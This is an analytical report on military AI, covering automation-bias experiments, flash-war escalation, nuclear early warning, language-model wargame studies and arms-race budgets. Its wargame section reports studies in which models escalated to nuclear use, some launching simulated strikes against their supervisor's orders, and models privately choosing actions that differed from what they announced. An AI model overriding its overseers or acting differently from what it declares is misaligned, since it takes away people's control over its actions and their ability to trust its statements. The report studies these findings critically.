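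More accurate automation can make people more prone to automation-bias errors. If a machine is wrong one time in ten and each check takes a minute, a user who checks everything finds an error about every ten minutes. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the user finds one about every 17 hours, and few people will keep checking carefully for that long. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is evidence about consistency as well as accuracy.

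A more accurate machine can still reduce the total number of mistakes, even if its user catches a smaller share of them. If the machine errs at rate *e* and the user catches a share *c* of the errors, uncaught errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of its outputs. With a 10 percent error rate and a user who catches 80 percent of errors, that is 2 percent of outputs. If the error rate drops to 1 percent and the user becomes careless and catches only 20 percent, it is 0.8 percent. More errors get through only if the share the user misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. For example, if the error rate halves from 2 to 1 percent but the user goes from catching 80 percent of errors to catching 50 percent, uncaught errors rise from 0.4 to 0.5 percent of outputs.

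### A survey in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn made the case for adoption in *Foreign Affairs* two years later.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly or fully hidden features and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Under both descriptions, the advice was right about half the time. In control rounds, participants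 got no advice and could not change their answer.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

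The curve is good evidence about who relies on AI most but weaker evidence about who relies on it too much, because the measure of switching includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The curve is also uncertain at the high-knowledge end, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both questions testing their knowledge of AI completely right. The peak was close to the average score, so the people "with a little knowledge" were fairly typical members of the public.

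Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its advice. Their accuracy in deciding whether to switch rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This result is smaller but more informative about whether knowledge helps.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant again did ten rounds.

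| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its descriptive tables | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

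The paper does not explain why the switching rates in its descriptive tables are about twice those in its text. Including the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, would lower the cadets' rate from 14 to about 12 percent, too little to explain the gap. One guess is that the rates in the text include switches in only one direction, such as from right answers to wrong ones. In both sets of figures, cadets switched much less often than the public.

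The last two rows are easier to reconcile. They cover the rounds in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The AI was wrong in about half of these, so the rate roughly doubles when only the rounds with wrong advice are counted. The lower figures therefore understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, which was about one time in twelve for cadets and nearly one time in five for members of the public.

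Cadets also switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing (4.6 percent). For the public, the rates were nearly identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Advisers with either description were right half the time in the experiment, but the cadets had no way to know that. In service, trusting a system described as tested would protect them only if somebody had actually done the testing, which is less certain since the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

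The cadets' advantage may have come partly from skill. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and background in AI. But background in AI did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, so the result gives little reason to think that lessons about AI made the difference. Military training might explain the gap, but so might West Point's admissions process or the public sample's spread across nine countries.

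The paper also reports that both groups showed much more algorithm aversion than automation bias, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. The paper also counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

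There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to war. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and they were not in danger. Comparing wing shapes is much simpler than judging whether a building is still a barracks. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Although the task was the same, as Kahn and colleagues point out, people's experience of AI had changed. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

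The order of events may matter most. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a system like Maven puts a labeled box around an object before an analyst has formed an opinion. Automation bias could be considerably stronger when the machine's answer comes first.

### Soldiers and realistic targeting

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting, with two experiments that used a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information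 eliminated this gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they judge recommendations well. Officers could approve too many strikes from both sources without favoring the machine, and preferring human analysts is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable. It is also hard to say whether closing the gap was an improvement, because the extra detail may have led people to approve good recommendations or only made weak ones look better supported.

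In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested faster decisions. They showed 81 officer cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an object-recognition program would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

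Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers detected no benefit from correct labels even in one set of films where cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. The cadets knew that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored them and trusted their eyes. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the clearer version of those films, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ran from a one-third fall to a 50 percent rise in the odds of a correct decision.

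Most of the evidence on senior officers' trust in AI comes from surveys. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in an imagined large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. They also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. These preferences are sensible, but stated trust does not show how an officer would act on a particular recommendation. Officers may also check the more precise systems less because they trust them more, as research on consistently accurate automation would predict.

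### Advisers that can argue

None of the aircraft experiments included a language model, which can generate confident arguments for a wrong answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that fluent, persuasive text can lead people to accept a model's errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in political debates than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was debating.

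The same paper describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible false information. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who relied on the model too much often skipped the work of understanding the task, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false statements even after hesitating. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and looked up specific details. A staff officer summarizing intelligence reports could do the same as the first group. But the participants were civilians doing ordinary tasks, and an officer who expects an enemy to plant false information might be more suspicious.

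### Remedies with evidence behind them

Simple warnings have a poor record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that telling users "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not work in a randomized trial. After American regulators found that Autopilot did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts and a feature that suspended its use by inattentive drivers. Drivers were not required to take any training and could ignore the written instructions. Four months later, the regulator opened a new investigation. The 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues concludes that users of such systems should have to meet qualification standards.

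Training is a plausible remedy, and an international declaration on military AI already asks states to provide it. The West Point results are encouraging, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive training or not. To test its effect directly, researchers would train a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers, give all of them the same mixture of good and bad advice, and repeat the test months later to see whether the effect lasts. They would also have to count how often soldiers rejected good advice, because soldiers who learned to reject all advice would show no automation bias.

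Interface design has been tested more directly. Studies disagree about whether explanations reduce reliance on bad advice. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Telling users how uncertain the model is, either as a number or in words such as "I'm not sure, but", has reduced overreliance in several experiments. Links to sources can also help, although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people open them and examine the evidence. A targeting display might therefore show the date of the newest image of the target beside the recommendation instead of behind a link.

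A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. In a targeting system, an analyst might have to label a building from recent images before seeing the software's label, and a disagreement would go to a second analyst. This takes time, so a headquarters that adopted AI for speed would be tempted to drop the check when the list of targets grew long.

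Armed forces could also use the experimenters' method of planting known errors among the machine's recommendations during an exercise. They would learn what share of the errors their reviewers catch, a figure missing from the public accounts of Maven. Planting errors regularly might keep reviewers alert by making the machine seem less reliable than it is, though too many could teach them to reject good advice.

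## Escalation faster than people can intervene

Every remedy for automation bias depends on people having time to use it. In a *flash war*, automated forces would escalate faster than people could intervene, much as trading programs can crash a market before anyone understands why. No flash war has happened, so the evidence about the risk comes from markets, false alarms and simulations. Some of it is weaker than headlines suggest.

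### How an exchange could run away

Suppose the United States and China both patrol the sea near Taiwan with armed drone boats. The boat that fires first usually wins, so both navies let their boats respond to an attack without human approval. Neither navy has tested its software against the other's, because both keep their software secret. A Chinese boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel. The American software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the Chinese boat's radar. The Chinese software classifies the jamming as a hostile act and fires, other boats on both sides join in, and missile batteries on shore start defending the boats. The fighting spreads so quickly that the first report is out of date by the time an officer has read it.

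Every machine in this example might be working as its designers intended. Specialists call it inadvertent escalation when someone acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other side to see the act as an escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a misfire. More reliable equipment would prevent some accidents, but two reliable systems could still misinterpret each other's actions.

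People can also follow vague orders. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, an officer understands an order to use force in self-defense but not start a war, even if what that means in practice is unclear. For a machine, programmers have to decide beforehand what counts as an attack and how strongly to respond.

However fast the responses come, an exchange grows only if each one is larger than the attack it answers. Suppose each side answers an attack with *r* times as many missiles as it believes the other side fired. After *n* responses, a single missile has led to a salvo of *rⁿ* missiles. The table shows the size of the latest salvo if commanders need an hour to understand what is happening and stop it.

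| Time per response | Responses in an hour | Salvo if *r* = 0.9 | Salvo if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.002 | 56,000 |

Both sides would run out of missiles long before reaching the last figure. With *r* below 1, faster responses end the exchange sooner, so a cautious navy might program its boats to fire back slightly less than they received. But the software responds to what it detects, so if it mistakes decoys for missiles, *r* can rise above 1 without anyone choosing to escalate.

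### Five seconds that stopped a crash

The usual analogy is the American stock-market crash of May 6, 2010, which regulators later reconstructed. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program based the pace of sales on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster.

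Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent. In the last 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The panic had already spread to individual shares, and some sold for a penny. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3:00. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

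A pause of this kind, called a circuit breaker, works because an exchange can stop everyone at once, so no trader loses by obeying. The exchange can also cancel the worst trades afterward. Two navies have no operator that can stop them both. If one pauses alone, the other may destroy its boats, which can't be undone, and the side that is winning has little reason to stop. Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout in war.

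Countries would also have trouble verifying a promise to install circuit breakers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. The paper points out that AI has no equivalent test. Even if an inspector could read a drone's software, the drone's owner could change the software the next day.

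### Brakes that need little or no agreement

A navy can still limit its own machines. It could let a boat fire four missiles and then require an officer's approval for more, or make the boat's permission to fire expire after ten minutes. Either limit would cap the early growth of an exchange, and the navy could impose it without the enemy's consent. However, an enemy who discovered the four-missile limit could use up the missiles with decoys and then attack.

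Rules about how uncrewed craft approach one another might prevent the first misreading. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre works, explored such rules in a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that the expert players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused them or agreed and then cheated. Their conclusion is plausible for rules that only make a vessel's behavior more predictable, such as keeping a minimum distance, but less so for limits on returning fire.

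Few people have worked on the problem. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that after a CNAS workshop on escalation between uncrewed systems, one participant guessed that attendees had spent more hours that day thinking about confidence-building measures for such systems than had gone into all previous work combined.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). A telephone call would be too slow to stop drone boats from firing on each other in the first minutes of a clash. But it might keep both governments from ordering a larger attack an hour later, when people would again have time to decide.

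### Bad decisions made faster

Despite the danger of fast machines, armed forces may be reluctant to keep people in the loop if their competitors don't. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who promoted AI in the American military, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

Whether speed matters more than accuracy depends on the task. Suppose a machine decides in 2 seconds and is wrong 10 percent of the time, while a human crew takes 30 seconds and is wrong 2 percent of the time. In a duel settled by the first accurate shot, the machine wins about nine times in ten, and the crew's better judgment hardly matters. When choosing which port to bomb tomorrow, saving 28 seconds doesn't help, and the crew's lower error rate is a clear advantage. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in missile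 defense and close combat between drones, and much weaker in planning a campaign.

Bad machines would also hurt the rival that used them, by mistakenly sinking its own boats or a neutral country's. The slower side can reduce the advantage of shooting first by spreading out its forces, using decoys and sending expendable boats. Even so, Scharre expects strong competitive pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some situations. Both sides could then have faster forces but no advantage over each other, as can also happen when they compete in numbers and spending.

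### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons must *always* work when an authorized leader orders their use, or they might not deter an enemy, but they must *never* work otherwise. Safeguards for one requirement can undermine the other. For example, an extra lock makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it can jam when a real order comes.

A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may plan to launch them on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrive. This leaves its leaders minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

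Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and a screen flashed the word "Launch", as the World Economic Forum (2018) recounts. The system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, knew the satellite warning system was new and distrusted it, and he thought a country starting a nuclear war would hardly begin with five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, though they could not have detected missiles still below the horizon. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he told his superiors, correctly, that the system was malfunctioning.

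His distrust was justified because he used evidence that the warning software did not have. If the missiles had been real, it would have been a terrible case of algorithm aversion. Scharre says that a program with fixed rules would have followed them. A current language model could probably also flag that five missiles would be a strange first strike, and could check the radar data within seconds. That makes it useful for a second opinion, but correctly objecting to one false alarm would not show that it would identify a real attack.

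Automation could help by combining satellite and radar data faster and more reliably. If it saved four minutes of analysis, leaders would have that much longer to think, unless the armed forces used the time to launch earlier. It could make things worse if leaders trusted it too much, or if a government linked warning systems directly to launch.

A model can also influence a nuclear decision through the advice it gives. Geist and Lohn (2018), writing for RAND, noted that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. For example, an officer who never lets software launch a missile may still read an AI summary of the enemy's intentions.

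### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time of the meeting, called this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI for warning and advice, and it has no system of inspection.

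Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested in May that Trump and Xi reaffirm the statement and perhaps go further. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed more broadly that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

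Taken literally, the first half would rule out any weapon that picks its own targets. The second half would not cover a skirmish between drone boats, where a flash war might start. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". Bessent's account did not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the leaders meant to reaffirm the 2024 statement. Neither government has explained how the new understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

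### Wargames with automated forces and language models

Few experiments have tested how the speed of automated forces affects a crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which players could choose how much their automated forces did on their own. Players used these settings to signal resolve and commitment, but the speed of the automated systems then led to inadvertent escalation. The study was exploratory and concerned forces that did not yet exist, so it shows how a flash war could begin but does not establish how likely one is.

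Most later experiments put language models in the role of national leaders or their advisers. They test whether a model chooses to escalate, which is a different danger from machines reacting too fast.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run imaginary nations. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, all five escalated in unpredictable ways, and the worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not solve the problem in a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes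 against their supervisor's orders.

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers modeled loosely on the Cold War. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

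At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a time limit, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. The result is still a good reason to test models under time pressure, because a model that looks restrained in open-ended games may escalate under a deadline.

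The game's rules explain part of the escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game, so restraint often lost. Payne's experiment is strong evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards it, but weaker evidence of what they would advise a real president.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". That is misleading because 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use, not the share of decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had carried an independent 9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 95 percent of games would have included it at least once.

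*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose actual use in under 2 percent. The gap between that figure and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because a 2 percent chance at each of 31 decisions would still lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games.

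The models' inconsistency may matter more to an officer seeking advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy. An officer who asked only once would see none of this variation. The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

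Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the goals experimenters set. In their game, two nuclear states with a border dispute avoided war when the models set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

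If goals are the cause, an army could reduce the risk by being careful about what it asks for. That would be only partly reassuring, since governments in a crisis usually have an objective and want advice on achieving it.

Simulations can show how a particular model's answers change with a deadline, a goal or a different country's name. Researchers can repeat them hundreds of times, which they could not do with cabinet ministers. But researchers cannot use them to estimate how often a real crisis would end in war, because there has never been a nuclear war between great powers to check the results against. Repeating a run also does not remove a model's bias. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. In the nuclear games, the models may likewise have been repeating material from Cold War books. None of these studies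 tested an officer and a model deciding together, which is how armed forces say they would use the models.

### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Other simulations have been less alarming. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Limited nuclear use would still be a catastrophe, but it falls short of the runaway exchange people usually imagine.

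Uncrewed forces could also make retaliation less urgent. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That argument would have been harder to make if a crew had died. But because nobody is on board, governments may also take more risks with their own drones and shoot more readily at other countries' drones. The RAND game suggested that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack. Drones could therefore make clashes more frequent but less dangerous.

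AI that helps leaders see what is happening could slow a crisis down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on whether countries can still retaliate after a first strike. A government confident that its submarines would survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The paper also predicts that automation bias will become less likely as people gain experience with AI, although the Patriot crews' trust in their system grew as it appeared to succeed.

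The strongest counterargument is that militaries have had automated air defenses for decades without a flash war, although crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. Air defenses also mostly shoot at incoming objects, so those on opposite sides of a border do not normally fight each other. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 came closer to the feared pattern, but the two were on the same side. Ukraine and Russia now use weapons with some autonomy against each other, but they were already at war, so another exchange of fire changes little. The harder test would be two rivals at peace whose armed machines meet every day and are allowed to return fire without human approval.

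## Does fielding military AI start an arms race in autonomous weapons?

In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Several powers have since done so. They are competing, but scholars define an arms race more narrowly than most people do.

### Abnormal growth and the security dilemma

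In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defense policies are in an arms race if competition between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Growth with domestic causes, such as a government's wish to keep shipyards busy, does not count. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent. Spending doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 percent, 7 years at 10 percent and 3 years at 25 percent. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but they commonly look for a rapid rise in spending or forces.

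An arms race can start even if neither side wants to attack. Suppose the United States stations armed drone boats in the Philippines to sink an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan. Chinese planners fear the same boats could blockade China's ports, so China builds boats to destroy them. American planners then take the Chinese boats as preparation for an invasion. Robert Jervis described this problem, called the security dilemma, in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Autonomy could make the problem worse, because a rival can photograph the boats but cannot see the rules in their software, and a cautious planner will assume the most threatening ones.

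Charles Glaser later pointed out that reducing a rival's security is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both states with the same military balance and less money. It can also make a war between them worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from these weapons, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

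### One percent of the budget

Scharre argues that the competition in military AI is not an arms race because spending on it is small. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said that AI was "not even a priority" in practice, even though defense leaders often talked about it.

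AI was clearly too small a part of the budget to drive total spending. If it takes 1 percent, doubling it in a year adds only one percentage point to overall growth. Total spending is also a poor test for a race in autonomy, because an army could give all its small drones terminal guidance without visibly changing its budget. At $100 each, guidance modules for all 2.4 million FPV drones that Ukraine's procurement agency delivered in 2025 would have cost $240 million, or 0.3 percent of Ukraine's military spending.

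### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

American plans for drones have grown greatly since Scharre's first estimate. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and logistics in contested areas for fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). It requested another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside piloted jets. A year earlier, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons. The categories do not match exactly, but the total rose from $16.5 billion to $74.6 billion, or about 5 percent of the whole fiscal 2027 request.

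The request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but that increase of more than 24,000 percent is misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, including training and maintenance, so much of the increase could be existing spending under a new label.

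Congress also looks unlikely to provide most of the money. Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation, Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill meant to include that money was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

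The Senate's version of the regular budget has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion already requested, DAWG would get about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. Approved money can also take a long time to become weapons. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

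The other three countries publish less. The table combines the best available figures for drones with total spending from *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks military spending.

| Country | Change in total military spending in 2025, after inflation | Drones and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7.5% | $74.6 billion requested for 2027, most of it unlikely to pass |
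| China | +7.4% | No published figure |
| Russia | +5.9% | Target of 130,000 large drones a year, in plans framed mostly as civilian |
| Ukraine | +20% | 2.4 million FPV drones delivered in 2025 |

Only Ukraine passes Wallace's 10 percent threshold, and a country fighting off an invasion would spend more with or without an arms race. American spending fell mostly because of a lack of new military aid for Ukraine. The 2027 American request would easily pass the threshold, since it is 42 percent larger than this year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense budget, expects a final total closer to $1 trillion, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026). That total would mean little or no growth.

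China's military spending has risen every year for 31 years, so another rise is weak evidence that it is reacting to American drones. China could also have multiplied its spending on autonomous weapons without outsiders being able to tell from the budget. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* explains that China's reports to the United Nations divide its spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment, the category that would include autonomous weapons, took 42.4 percent in 2024, the highest share on record.

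By Wallace's definition, military AI has not produced an arms race among these countries. A race could still happen inside a flat budget if armed forces bought drones instead of other weapons. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if budget reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would have to decide how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).

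### Quantity, adaptation and delegated authority

States can compete over how many autonomous weapons they have, how fast they improve them, or how much autonomy they give them, and the evidence differs for each kind of competition.

Russia and Ukraine are plainly competing to field more drones, although they also need huge numbers just to replace the ones they use up. The United States and China have done less than their rhetoric suggests. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones in response to China. By 2025 the program was "limping along" without steady funding or a permanent home (Defense One, 2026). Competition with China had changed US plans much more than US production.

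The evidence is strongest for a race in adaptation. In Ukraine, both armies jammed radio-controlled drones, and engineers responded by adding onboard guidance. Drones that could get through the jamming made nets, decoys and interceptors more important, and Ukrainian companies have since begun to automate the interceptors. Each step was a response to a particular enemy measure, which is much better evidence that the two sides are reacting to each other than two budgets rising in the same year.

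Private drone schools speed up the Russian side of this cycle. Bondar found that the schools add new drone models to their courses almost immediately and pass what pilots learn back to the engineers. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the Pentagon's 2027 budget, said drones and the defenses against them now evolve in weeks, compared with years for ordinary American weapons.

Biologists use "arms race" for this kind of competition, in which predators evolve sharper claws and prey evolve thicker armor. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* accepts the term in this looser sense. Scharre applies it to reaction times in battle, but it fits drone design in Ukraine at least as well.

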